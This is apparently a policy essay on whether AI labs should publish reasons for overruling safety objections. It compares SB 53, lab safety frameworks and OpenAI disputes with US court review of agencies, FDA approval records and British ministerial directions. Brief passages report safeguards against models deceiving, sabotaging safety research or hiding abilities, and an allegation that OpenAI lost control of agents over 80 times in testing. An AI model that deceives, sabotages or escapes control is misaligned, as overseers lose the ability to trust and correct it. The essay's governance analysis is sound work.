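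OpenAI has two frameworks. It designates the newer one as its framework under SB 53, so California can penalise the company for not following it. But the promise to publish "our reasoning for the deployment decision" is in the older document, which OpenAI says includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. If a court accepted that division, the company's best promise about reasons would probably not be enforceable under SB 53, although a misleading statement about it could still break other laws. Anthropic also has a compliance framework for California that is separate from its main safety policy. Because SB 53 turns voluntary promises into legal duties, it gives a company's lawyers a motive to keep the more ambitious promises in a separate document.

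In its guidelines on safety cases, published on September 28, 2026, OpenAI also argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). It treats full safety cases as a goal, since AI models change too unpredictably for the rigour possible in aviation or nuclear power. Such a rule would cover the period before release, when two OpenAI employees emailed executives about weak monitoring. However, someone writing a safety case has little reason to mention a colleague who disagreed.

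### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise

In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic promised to publish summaries of its reports on capabilities and safeguards when it released a model, and to release information periodically about internal reports of possible non-compliance with the policy. The company could have left out of those periodic disclosures a decision by its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer to overrule a safety objection, because such a decision would have complied with the policy.

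Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now publishes periodic risk reports, which assess the dangers from its models as a whole. These reports can contain a much fuller argument than a list of test results. They are poorly suited to disclosing overrides, though, because the next report may appear months after a dispute about a launch, when events have already settled it.

The company has published internal criticism at least once. In October 2025 it released a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work, along with a review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's safety arguments. The team accepted the report's overall conclusion, so the company did not overrule it, and criticism is easier to publish when the critics end up agreeing. Still, the release shows that a lab can publish its staff's doubts alongside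 its official case without obvious harm to itself.

In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind made a narrower promise. It aimed to share information with the appropriate governments if it found that a model had reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. An overruled objection would rarely trigger this, because the council that approved the release would have judged the safeguards adequate, leaving no unmitigated risk to report in the company's official view. In September 2025 Google extended its safety-case reviews to some large internal deployments, so someone has to justify more decisions in writing.

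The answers are similar across all seven documents:

| Document | What the company explains | Who reads it | Maximum penalty | Must it disclose an overruled objection and say why it was rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Its framework; summaries of risk assessments | The public; for internal use, the state | $1 million per violation | No |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Its framework; a transparency report for each model | The public | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
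| EU Code of Practice | Why the risks are acceptable, what would change that, how it decided | The AI Office; sometimes the public, in summary | Under the AI Act, 3% of turnover or €15 million | Not expressly, though an honest account of the decision might |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Its reasoning for deployment | The public, with redactions | None of its own | No |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Why the risks are acceptable, and when that may lapse | Mainly regulators; the public gets details of the assessments | SB 53's | No |
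| Anthropic's policy, October 2024 | Summaries of capability and safeguards reports | The public; the board and trust see more | None of its own | Not to the public |
| Google DeepMind's framework, February 2025 | Why a model with critical capabilities is safe enough | An internal council; sometimes governments | None of its own | No |

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over SB 53 began about a month after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Altman said it was the first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of releasing it without safeguards that the framework required. These safeguards were meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. Nolan (2026) reported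 the accusation and OpenAI's denial in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In the safety report released with the model, the company had said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. It also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

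The disputed passage is a row in a table. In one column, OpenAI describes the risk that a model able to get round its safeguards could compromise its oversight "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The next column requires the company to have safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend, before large-scale internal deployment, and it doesn't repeat the condition about autonomy. OpenAI reads the condition as applying to this requirement too, which is possible but isn't the natural way to read a list of requirements. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the text was unambiguous and that OpenAI was avoiding admitting it hadn't followed its plan.

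The parties also disagreed about the facts. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes it believed were informative. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company couldn't be sure that the new one lacked the ability. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Under SB 53, the company could have done this by amending its framework and publishing a justification.

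The episode is encouraging in one respect for supporters of a duty to publish reasons. Because the framework was public and OpenAI had put its interpretation in writing at launch, outsiders could compare the two and argue about whether the company had followed its rule. They found a weak spot within days, without needing a leak.

But a duty to explain overrides might not have applied. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the finding that the model lacked long-range autonomy. If so, leadership and its advisers agreed, and there was no override unless someone lower down had objected. The statement also shows that OpenAI will tell the public the group's conclusion when it supports the release. Without a rule requiring disclosure either way, OpenAI's silence about the group's view on another model may or may not mean that the group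 objected.

The attorney general's office has announced no action over GPT-5.3-Codex. It told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but wouldn't confirm or deny any investigation. The lack of action doesn't clear the company, since prosecutors decline to pursue many violations. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law only requires a company to pick its own safety plan, describe it honestly and change it when necessary.

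In September, the group made a second allegation, that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). This complaint is stronger in one way, because it depends less on how a table is worded. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says that it assesses loss-of-control risk and publishes details of its assessments when a model launches, so anyone can look for them.

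### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, not over either of these releases. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its first page, but not SB 53, although the unfair competition law lets a plaintiff rely on violations of other statutes. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, plus court orders and any profits from the alleged violations, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). A court would have to count 400 violations against one defendant to reach the $1 million maximum for a single violation of SB 53.

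California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, kept testing dangerous models despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain them, and misled the public about how closely it watched those tests. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major lab has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

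According to the complaint, OpenAI also told investigators that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, while it had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. The gap may have innocent explanations, such as some incidents being minor or still under investigation.

Bonta's office had served a subpoena at the end of September. The office says OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. If Bonta is right, even a state with subpoena power has struggled to learn what the company knew before the attack. A signed statement of each override would at least give investigators a specific document to demand.

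## How do courts make government agencies justify their decisions?

American government agencies already have to produce something like that signed statement. When an agency limits a pollutant or cancels a car safety rule, the people it harms can usually sue, and the agency then has to defend the reasons it gave. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, courts must set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Act defines neither word, so judges have worked out what they mean case by case. They ask whether the agency thought about the problem and explained its decision, not whether they would have made the same one.

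### Reasons given at the time

The oldest part of the doctrine comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Commission was considering their plans to reorganise the company. The Commission accepted that they had acted openly and paid a fair price, but it refused to let them convert the shares into stock of the new company, as other holders could. It made them give the shares up at cost plus 4% interest, and said it was applying principles courts had laid down for trustees.

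The justices found that the precedents didn't forbid the purchases. By then the Commission's lawyers had a better argument. They said that managers control the timing of a reorganisation, and that the Commission knew from long experience how easily insiders could exploit that. The court agreed that the Commission could have relied on this experience, but found that it hadn't done so when it made the order. A court can judge an agency's order only on the grounds the agency gave, so the justices sent the case back.

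Justice Hugo Black, dissenting in *Chenery*, thought the court was objecting only to wording. The managers had paid about $328,000 for shares that would have a book value of about $1.16 million under their own plan, and he thought that was an obvious reason to stop them. He warned that courts could trap agencies in a "quagmire of minutiae". He had a point, because the Commission reached the same result on remand with a fuller explanation, and Justice Frank Murphy's 1947 opinion for the court upheld it. An AI lab that lost a similar case could probably also keep its decision by explaining it more fully. But the *Chenery* rule stops lawyers from inventing a better reason once they know how a decision turned out.

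An agency might try to escape the rule by giving no reasons. In the late 1960s, Tennessee wanted to build a six-lane motorway through Overton Park in Memphis, destroying 26 acres and cutting off the zoo. Congress had banned federal money for roads through public parks if a "feasible and prudent" alternative existed. The Secretary of Transportation approved the road anyway, without explaining what was wrong with the alternatives. When residents and conservation groups sued, the government offered affidavits that officials had written for the lawsuit.

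In *Citizens To Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), Justice Thurgood Marshall dismissed affidavits defending the approval of a highway through a park as after-the-fact rationalisations. He held that the law didn't require the Secretary of Transportation to make formal findings, but that the trial court had to examine the full record that was before the Secretary when he decided. If that record didn't reveal his reasons, the court could make the officials testify. Officials who had written down their findings at the time could avoid testifying unless there was strong evidence of bad faith. A duty for AI labs could give executives a similar choice between signing their reasons at launch and explaining them under oath later.

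### Overruling the hearing examiner

The phrase "hard look" became famous through a dispute over the licence for Channel 5, a Boston television station. Of the early cases, this one most closely resembles an override at an AI lab. Four companies wanted the licence. Herbert Sharfman, a hearing examiner at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), heard the evidence and recommended WHDH, the company already running the station. He argued that a good record was a better guide to future service than rivals' promises. The commissioners overruled him and chose Boston Broadcasters. They accepted many of his findings but considered WHDH's record only average, held its ownership by a Boston newspaper against it, and preferred a company whose owners would help run the station.

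In *Greater Boston Television Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (1970), Judge Harold Leventhal upheld the commissioners' decision to reject their own examiner's result. He wrote that a court should intervene if "danger signals" suggest that an agency hasn't taken a hard look at the main problems. The rejection had made the judges more alert, but the commissioners had shown that they knew what the examiner had concluded and had explained why they disagreed. Leventhal added that their departures from the examiner's decision would have been vulnerable if they hadn't shown that they had considered it attentively.

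A duty to give reasons would require much the same of a chief executive. But a court that saw only the executive's statement would lack a check that the Boston judges had, because they could read the examiner's decision alongside the commissioners' reply. By contrast, the government can usually withhold ordinary staff advice as privileged.

Lawyers now use *hard-look review* to mean a court's check that an agency considered the evidence and the main alternatives and explained its choice rationally. The agency is supposed to take the hard look, but in practice judges often examine the decision closely themselves.

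### The airbags nobody discussed

The best-known example is *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983), a car safety case in which Justice Byron White wrote the Supreme Court's opinion. The Department of Transportation had required seatbelts in all cars since the late 1960s, but too few people wore them. It turned to "passive restraints", which protect people without their having to do anything, such as airbags and automatic belts that stay attached to the door and close around the occupant. In 1977 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year.

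The government imposed, amended, withdrew and reimposed a passive-restraint requirement over about 60 rulemaking notices. The 1977 version let manufacturers choose between airbags and automatic belts, starting with large cars in the 1982 model year. In 1981, with a new administration in office and the car industry in trouble, the agency reconsidered the requirement and then withdrew it entirely.

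The agency explained that it had expected manufacturers to put airbags in 60% of new cars, but they now planned to put automatic belts in about 99%. Drivers could easily detach most of these belts and leave them detached, so the rule might save few lives despite costing about $1 billion. The agency also feared that an expensive failure would turn people against safety rules in general. State Farm and other insurers challenged the withdrawal.

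If detachable belts were the problem, the agency could have required airbags, which it still believed were effective. White found "not one sentence" about that option in its explanation. In court, the withdrawal's defenders described difficulties with compulsory airbags, such as fitting them in small cars and overcoming public hostility. These may have been good reasons, but the agency hadn't given them, so under *Chenery* they came too late. All nine justices agreed on this point. White didn't demand that agencies discuss every conceivable alternative, but this agency had to address airbags because they were one of the two devices that the existing rule already allowed.

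The justices split five to four over the detachable belts. In surveys of Volkswagen Rabbits, 34% of people in cars with manual belts used them, compared with 84% in cars with automatic belts. The agency replied that the cars with automatic belts wouldn't start until the driver fastened the belt, and that their buyers weren't typical. White thought these reasons entitled the agency to discount the surveys, but he found that it had missed a basic difference between the two kinds of belt. Forgetful drivers might benefit a lot from automatic belts, because a manual belt has to be fastened on every trip, whereas an automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until somebody detaches it.

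Justice William Rehnquist and three colleagues thought the agency had explained this part well enough. It had predicted a small increase in belt use and decided that the increase wasn't worth the cost. Rehnquist also thought it perfectly reasonable for a new administration to weigh costs and benefits differently from the last one. The nine justices disagreed about whether the same explanation was adequate, which suggests that a clear legal test of an AI lab's reasons may be hard to devise.

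White's summary of the law has outlasted the dispute about belts. A decision is normally arbitrary if the agency:

1. relied on factors that Congress didn't intend it to consider;
2. entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem;
3. gave an explanation that conflicts with the evidence it had; or
4. gave an explanation too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of opinion.

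This time the remand led to a different policy. According to a Department of Justice brief in a later case, the Secretary of Transportation went on to require passive restraints in all new cars, phased in over four years from September 1986. The rule would have lapsed if states with two-thirds of the population had required people to wear seatbelts. The court was not solely responsible for the new policy, since the Secretary could have withdrawn the requirement again with a better explanation, but having to discuss airbags made it harder to drop them.

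### Changes of policy and contrived reasons

In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court clarified how much an agency must explain when it reverses itself, which *State Farm* had left in some doubt. For years the FCC had generally not punished broadcasters for a single swear word on live television. It changed that policy in 2004 and then found two of Fox's awards shows indecent. The court held, by five votes to four, that the agency had explained the change adequately. An agency must acknowledge that it is changing its policy and give good reasons for the new one, but it doesn't have to prove that the new policy is better than the old. It must give a more detailed explanation if it contradicts its earlier findings of fact, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy.

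An agency can also give a good reason that isn't its real one. In 2018 the Commerce Secretary, Wilbur Ross, announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. Experts at the Census Bureau had advised against the question because they expected fewer households to respond and thought existing government records would provide better data on citizenship. Ross overruled them, saying the Department of Justice needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act.

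In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), five justices held that Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross could reject the Census Bureau's advice against adding a citizenship question to the 2020 census, because he had considered the evidence and explained his choice. But a different group of five sent the decision back because the explanation was "contrived". Chief Justice John Roberts was in both majorities. Internal documents and testimony showed that Ross had wanted the question since soon after he took office, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The government ran the census without the question.

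Ross's written explanation looked fine by itself. Judges could tell that it wasn't the real reason only because the challengers had obtained emails and testimony from inside the government, and courts rarely allow that kind of search. Similarly, a lab's chief executive could cite a rival's model as the reason for a launch when the real reason was an approaching share sale, and readers of the published statement couldn't tell.

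### How strict are the judges?

Two recent Supreme Court cases show how much the strictness of review can vary. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the FCC had relaxed its limits on how many newspapers and broadcasters one company could own in a local market. It predicted from poor data that the change was unlikely to do much harm to ownership by women and minorities. The justices unanimously upheld the decision because the FCC had asked the public for evidence, admitted the gaps and made a reasonable prediction, and the law didn't generally require it to conduct its own studies.

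*Ohio v. EPA* (2024) concerned an Environmental Protection Agency plan to reduce ozone pollution that drifts across state lines. The agency had based the plan's limits on which controls were cost-effective across 23 states, but lower courts then put the plan on hold in about half of them. The Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend the rest while the litigation continued, because the agency hadn't explained why the same limits still made sense with fewer states. The agency had said that the plan should continue if some states dropped out, but the majority didn't think this answered the question. Justice Amy Coney Barrett replied in dissent that the limits didn't seem to depend on the number of states, and that hardly anyone had raised the problem in time.

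One can reconcile the two cases up to a point. The FCC had weak evidence but faced up to the weakness, while the EPA left a question unanswered. A lab's lawyers would probably conclude that they should answer every objection anyone had made, which could produce very long documents. (In *Seven County* in 2025, the court told judges to defer more to agencies' environmental reviews, partly because of the delay that strict review had caused.)

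Some scholars think courts should demand much less. Gersen and Vermeule (2016), in *Thin Rationality Review*, counted 64 cases since the *State Farm* term in which the Supreme Court decided whether an agency had acted arbitrarily. Agencies lost only five on that ground alone, a win rate of 92%. They did less well in the appeals courts, winning 64% of such cases according to one study that Gersen and Vermeule cite. Most of those cases involved a single labour agency, though, and the EPA won nearly 80% of its cases.

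These win rates don't settle how strict the courts are. As Gersen and Vermeule acknowledge, strict review might make agencies prepare their decisions more carefully and so win more often. The government's lawyers also choose which defeats to appeal to the Supreme Court and may pick their strongest cases. And the count ended before agencies lost the census and ozone cases.

Gersen and Vermeule argue mainly from how rational people decide when they are short of time and information. An agency may reasonably choose an option without comparing it with every alternative, because the comparison would take more time and effort than it was worth. It may also know things from experience that it can't easily explain to a judge. They conclude that courts should accept a decision if the agency had some reason for it, including a reason for not investigating further, and strike down only those with no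 real basis. Part of their argument is out of date because it relied on a doctrine that let agencies decide which factors were relevant under an ambiguous law, and the Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024.

In *Baltimore Gas*, decided in the same term as *State Farm*, the Supreme Court accepted the nuclear regulator's assumption that permanently stored waste would have no significant effect on the environment. It reasoned that judges should be at their "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Forecasts about what criminals will do with a new AI model would probably qualify for the same deference.

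AI raises a further difficulty because even a model's designers often can't explain why it gives a particular answer. *Machine Rulemaking* (2025), a note in the Harvard Law Review, concludes that agencies that base rules on such models could probably satisfy the courts by describing how they designed, trained and tested the models, though this wouldn't always make their decisions usefully transparent. By the same logic, a lab could justify a release with test results, even if nobody understood exactly why the model behaved as it did.

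One argument for judicial deference is that agencies have expertise that generalist judges lack. That argument partly works against a chief executive who overrules a safety group, because the specialists are usually the ones overruled. The testers who felt that GPT-4o was "slightly off" had just the sort of knowledge that Gersen and Vermeule describe, and couldn't put it into words. Thin review would give leeway to the executives who overruled them but wouldn't help the testers.

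### An invented release, with two memos

Suppose a company's safety framework requires its misuse filter to let through no more than 1% of test attacks before a public release. In the final tests, 80 of 2,000 attacks get through, or 4%. The safety group advises a three-week delay to retrain the filter. The chief executive releases the model on schedule, because a rival has been selling a similar one for two months. (The company, the figures and both memos are made up.)

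The vague memo reads: "Leadership carefully considered the safety group's recommendation. Given our safeguards and the availability of comparable models, we judged the remaining risk acceptable."

The specific memo gives the 4% result, the 1% limit and the group's request for three weeks. It reports that the new model completed 61 of the company's 100 hacking tasks and the rival's model completed 58, and that the rival's filter let through 5% of the same attacks. Delay would therefore keep very little from attackers. The chief executive considered selling only to vetted customers, but rejected this because attackers could still use the rival's model. The company will suspend any account after five blocked requests.

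A court applying the four *State Farm* grounds might judge the memos like this:

| Ground | Vague memo | Specific memo |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on an improper factor | Can't tell, because no law settles whether a rival's product may count | Can't tell, for the same reason |
| Ignored an important aspect | Fails: omits the test result, the limit and the alternatives | Probably passes |
| Conflicts with the evidence | Hard to fail, because it contains so few facts | Passes if the figures for the rival are right |
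| Implausible | Passes | Passes |

The vague memo fails for the same reason as the withdrawal of the airbag rule. It mentions the recommendation but doesn't discuss the failed test that prompted it. However, the memo is hard to contradict with evidence because it states so few facts. If courts punished false statements but not omissions, a careful lawyer would always recommend the vague memo.

The specific memo gives critics much more to check. Suppose the company's own records showed that the rival's filter let through 0.5% of the attacks, not 5%. Attacks would then succeed eight times as often against the new model as against the rival's, which would conflict with the claim that delay would achieve little. The chief executive might well notice this conflict while writing the memo, before any court was involved.

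A critic could also check the promise to suspend accounts. If every attack has an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker who gets five tries has about an 18% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.96⁵). An attacker who opens ten accounts gets 50 tries, which raises the chance to about 87%, or about 40% with a filter that met the 1% limit. The memo doesn't mention people opening new accounts. A strict judge might call that an important aspect of the problem, while a lenient one might call it a technical detail for the company, and many judges would miss it unless somebody pointed it out.

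The later cases add two more tests. Under *Fox*, the company would have to admit that it was departing from its own 1% limit, and explain more fully if customers had relied on that limit. The specific memo comes close to doing this. Under *Department of Commerce*, the memo would fail if emails showed that the chief executive had chosen the launch date to suit a share sale and then asked staff to find a justification.

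If a court rejected the vague memo, the company could submit the specific one and keep selling the model, much as the Securities and Exchange Commission kept its order against the managers. But the public would at least have learned about the 4%.

### What a company lacks

None of this law applies to AI companies today, because the Administrative Procedure Act covers only authorities of the United States government. To extend hard-look review to labs, a legislature would have to supply several things that the courts take for granted.

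Most basically, courts need a law that establishes which considerations count. Congress gave the protection of parks special weight in the highway laws and made safety the main concern in the law on car standards, so judges could tell when an agency had got its priorities wrong. Even an agency escapes this kind of review if there is "no law to apply", in the words Marshall quoted, and that describes most AI releases quite well. A court could use the company's own safety framework instead, but that, like SB 53, would give companies a reason to leave their more ambitious promises out of the framework.

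Agencies also leave a written record. In *State Farm*, the judges could read the agency's earlier praise of airbags, and in *Ohio v. EPA* they could read comments outsiders sent before the plan became final. A lab doesn't invite public comments on a launch, and outsiders seldom know which alternatives its staff proposed. Agency staff also work under other rules that encourage honesty. *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) lists their oath of office, civil service and whistleblower protections, and the Freedom of Information Act. California protects some AI employees who blow the whistle, but nobody can use a freedom-of-information request to get a private company's test results.

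A more fundamental difference is that agencies are supposed to serve the public, using powers that Congress has delegated to them. Courts don't apply the *Chenery* rule to everybody, even within government. As Kevin Stack points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (2007), they regularly uphold laws for reasons that Congress never gave. A company is allowed to pursue profit, and courts reviewing directors' decisions usually accept any rational business purpose. "We needed the revenue" might be an honest and lawful reason for overruling a safety objection. OpenAI's main business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose, but generally only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty.

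Courts can set aside an agency's badly explained decision, but no equivalent order exists for an AI release. A law could create one for models that run on a company's own servers. But the Supreme Court ruled on the car-safety rule about 20 months after the agency withdrew it, and even then the justices let the agency keep the requirement suspended while it reconsidered. A lab would probably have replaced its model several times by then, so a specialist regulator might be a better reviewer than a court.

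## What happens where officials must publish why they overruled experts?

Some decision-makers already have to publish their reasons for overruling experts, even if nobody sues them. The closest examples are the officials who approve new drugs in the United States, British ministers who spend money against their civil servants' advice, managers at the American nuclear regulator, and Meta, which answers recommendations from an outside board. Meta is the only private company among them, and it accepted the duty voluntarily.

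### The drug-approval rule

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies can sell in the United States. Its doctors, statisticians and other scientists each review an application, and senior officials make the decision. Those officials can overrule the reviewers, but they can't keep the disagreement private. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, the FDA must publish an "action package" within 30 days of approving a drug with a new active ingredient. The package includes:

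- a summary review, which gives the conclusions of every discipline, notes disagreements within the team and how the agency resolved them, and explains any "nonconcurrence with review conclusions";
- a decision document from the directors in charge, who must add a separate review if they disagree with the summary;
- the names of staff who took part in the decision and agree to be named.

The summary review is due within 48 hours of the approval unless it needs redacting. Trade secrets stay confidential. The law also forbids managers from altering a scientist's review once it is final.

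When the FDA approves a drug, it must publish its staff's reviews, even if nobody has filed an objection. A statistician who thinks the drug doesn't work writes that in the review as part of the job, so it is published with everything else. An AI lab under the same rule would publish its testers' report and the chief executive's answer to it. Readers could then see for themselves whether the company had overruled its testers, even if the same council weighs the evidence and approves the release.

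Disagreements are fairly common. *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration Regarding Approval of Novel Therapeutic Agents* (MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) covers the packages for all 174 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2011 to 2015 and reports a disagreement in 42 of them, or 24%. Most concerned the terms of approval, such as safety warnings or follow-up studies, and only 12 packages recorded a dispute over whether to approve the drug. In those disputes, the people closest to the data usually opposed approval. Medical reviewers did so in five of the six they took part in and statisticians in three of four, but division directors did so in only one of nine.

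In 11 of the 12 disputed approvals, the FDA required further studies or a plan to manage the drug's risks. The FDA also attaches such conditions to many drugs that nobody opposes, and MacGregor and colleagues don't compare disputed approvals with undisputed ones, so it's unclear whether the objectors won these conditions as a compromise.

The FDA also consults outside advisory panels, and a separate provision requires officials to document their rationale after a panel reports. According to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, the FDA's final decision went against 25 of 207 panel votes on first approvals between 2010 and 2021. In 20 of those 25 cases, the FDA approved a drug that the panel had voted against. Some of these approvals may have followed new trial results, in which case the agency did not really overrule the panel.

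The FDA doesn't always comply promptly. *Letter to FDA Addressing Recent Failures to Disclose New Drug Application Approval*, from the campaign group Public Citizen, criticizes the agency for not releasing approval packages on time. The FDA has also begun to replace the separate reviews with a single integrated one, and MacGregor and colleagues question whether readers will still be able to see who disagreed. An AI company that had to publish one agreed safety report could make its internal disagreements hard to see in the same way.

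### Three drugs that staff opposed

Eteplirsen treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that wastes muscle and kills most patients as young adults. Boys with the disease make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle. The manufacturer, Sarepta, had run its main trial on 12 boys. In another study, the drug raised average dystrophin from 0.16% to 0.44% of the normal amount.

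FDA reviewers thought this was far too little to help, and a panel of outside advisers narrowly sided with them in April 2016. But Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug centre, thought the increase was reasonably likely to benefit patients. That is the legal test for "accelerated approval", a provisional approval based on an indirect sign of benefit while the company runs another trial. Ellis Unger, whose office had reviewed the drug, appealed against her decision. A board led by the acting chief scientist, Luciana Borio, largely agreed with him about the science, but the FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, deferred to Woodcock.

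The FDA approved eteplirsen that September and published the full record of the dispute. Unger had called the drug "a scientifically elegant placebo". In her decision memo, Woodcock based the approval on the dystrophin data. According to Borio's report, she had also argued that Sarepta needed money to keep developing similar drugs. A company's finances do not affect whether its drug works, and the public learned of this argument only because the FDA published other people's accounts as well as Woodcock's. An AI lab that published only its chief executive's statement could keep a similar argument hidden.

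Publication had little visible effect on the FDA. It approved three more drugs of the same type over the next five years, again because they raised dystrophin. Sarepta missed the original deadline for its follow-up trial. Outside the agency, though, the insurer Anthem soon refused to pay for eteplirsen because Sarepta hadn't shown that the drug helped patients.

Aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug from Biogen, was harder to defend in one respect, because two large trials had already tested it. Biogen stopped both in 2019 when the drug seemed to be failing. Fuller data then suggested that a high dose had slowed patients' decline slightly in one trial but not in the other. In November 2020, 10 of 11 outside advisers voted that the favourable trial couldn't serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain.

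The FDA gave aducanumab accelerated approval in June 2021 on different grounds. The drug clears amyloid plaques, clumps of protein in the brain, and officials judged that this was reasonably likely to slow Alzheimer's disease. They hadn't asked the advisers to vote on that argument, and three advisers resigned. The published reviews showed that the head of the agency's biostatistics office had also opposed the approval.

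Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, decided in 2022 to pay for aducanumab only for patients in clinical trials, and Biogen gave up the drug in 2024. The memos should not get credit for these decisions, since the advisers had criticised the evidence in public months before the approval. The memos were also incomplete. Congressional investigators later needed internal documents to establish that FDA staff had unusually close dealings with Biogen, including many contacts that the agency hadn't properly recorded.

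Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's centre for biological products, overruled his staff twice on Elevidys, Sarepta's one-time gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. In June 2023 he gave it accelerated approval against his reviewers' advice, though an outside panel had narrowly supported approval. He limited the approval to children aged four and five who could still walk.

A larger trial then missed its main target, a score for how well the children moved. Reviewers and two senior officials, Nicole Verdun and Lola Fashoyin-Aje, opposed a wider approval. Marks pointed to better results on secondary measures, such as how quickly children got up from the floor. In June 2024 he extended the approval to nearly all patients aged four and over, including those who couldn't walk. The FDA published his memo and theirs.

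In 2025 two teenagers who couldn't walk died of liver failure after treatment. Sarepta stopped supplying the drug to patients who couldn't walk, and in November the FDA withdrew its approval for them and added its most prominent type of warning. The memos let anyone see that both boys belonged to a group Marks had added over his staff's objections. The staff had mainly doubted that the drug worked, and the label already warned of liver damage, so the deaths don't fully vindicate them, though a serious risk is much harder to justify when the benefit is in doubt.

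In each case the official went ahead knowing the dissent would become public. Marks did so twice in a year. Publication evidently doesn't deter officials who are sure that the reviewers are too cautious, and chief executives who overrule safety staff are often just as sure that their staff are. But these three cases are famous because they were so bitter, and if an official backed down for fear of publication, there would be no approval to study.

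### British ministers and their spending

Each British government department has a permanent secretary, a career civil servant who runs it and answers personally to Parliament for its spending. The Institute for Government, a think tank, lists the Treasury's four tests for spending: regularity (roughly, whether the department has the legal authority), propriety, value for money and feasibility. If a minister's proposed spending fails any test, the permanent secretary must ask for a written order, called a ministerial direction. The civil servants then carry out the policy, and the minister takes responsibility for it.

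Officials have a strong motive to ask for a direction. Peter Riddell, then head of the Institute for Government, told Civil Service World that a direction usually follows "a long period of vigorous argument" and protects the permanent secretary when a parliamentary committee asks questions. Since 2011, the presumption has been that departments will publish directions, according to the government's collection of *Ministerial Directions*.

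In June 2015 Richard Heaton, permanent secretary at the Cabinet Office, objected to a £3 million grant for Kids Company, a London charity for vulnerable children. The charity had repeatedly run short of money despite years of public funding, and he doubted the grant would be good value. Two ministers, Oliver Letwin and Matthew Hancock, directed him to pay it. They argued that a restructured charity deserved a last chance and that a sudden closure would hurt the children. Kids Company closed in August, days after it received the money.

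Parliamentary committees used the letters to question the ministers. Nobody could dispute who had warned whom, and the ministers looked foolish. But in 2021 a High Court judge found that the restructuring would probably have worked if the charity hadn't faced allegations of abuse, which the police found no evidence to support. The published letters had made it easy to blame the ministers within weeks, more than five years before the ruling showed that the risk they took had been fairly reasonable.

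Directions are rare. Hansard (2000), the official record of Parliament, records 26 from 1990 to July 2000, with no more than five in any year. Ministers issued seven in 2018, five in 2019 and 19 in 2020, according to Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds*. Most of the 2020 directions concerned support for businesses during the pandemic, when officials couldn't show that emergency schemes would be good value and ministers didn't want to wait. Six of those published that June came from the business secretary, Alok Sharma. The rule can evidently work in an emergency, although issuing many directions may make each one less embarrassing.

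However, only some concerns trigger this process. In July 2020 the head of the tax authority asked the chancellor, Rishi Sunak, for a direction on Eat Out to Help Out, a subsidy for restaurant meals, because of doubts about its value for money. Sunak gave one. The government's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, later told a public inquiry that he hadn't known about the scheme before Sunak announced it. Nobody had a duty to object formally if the scheme might spread the virus, as an official did if it might waste money.

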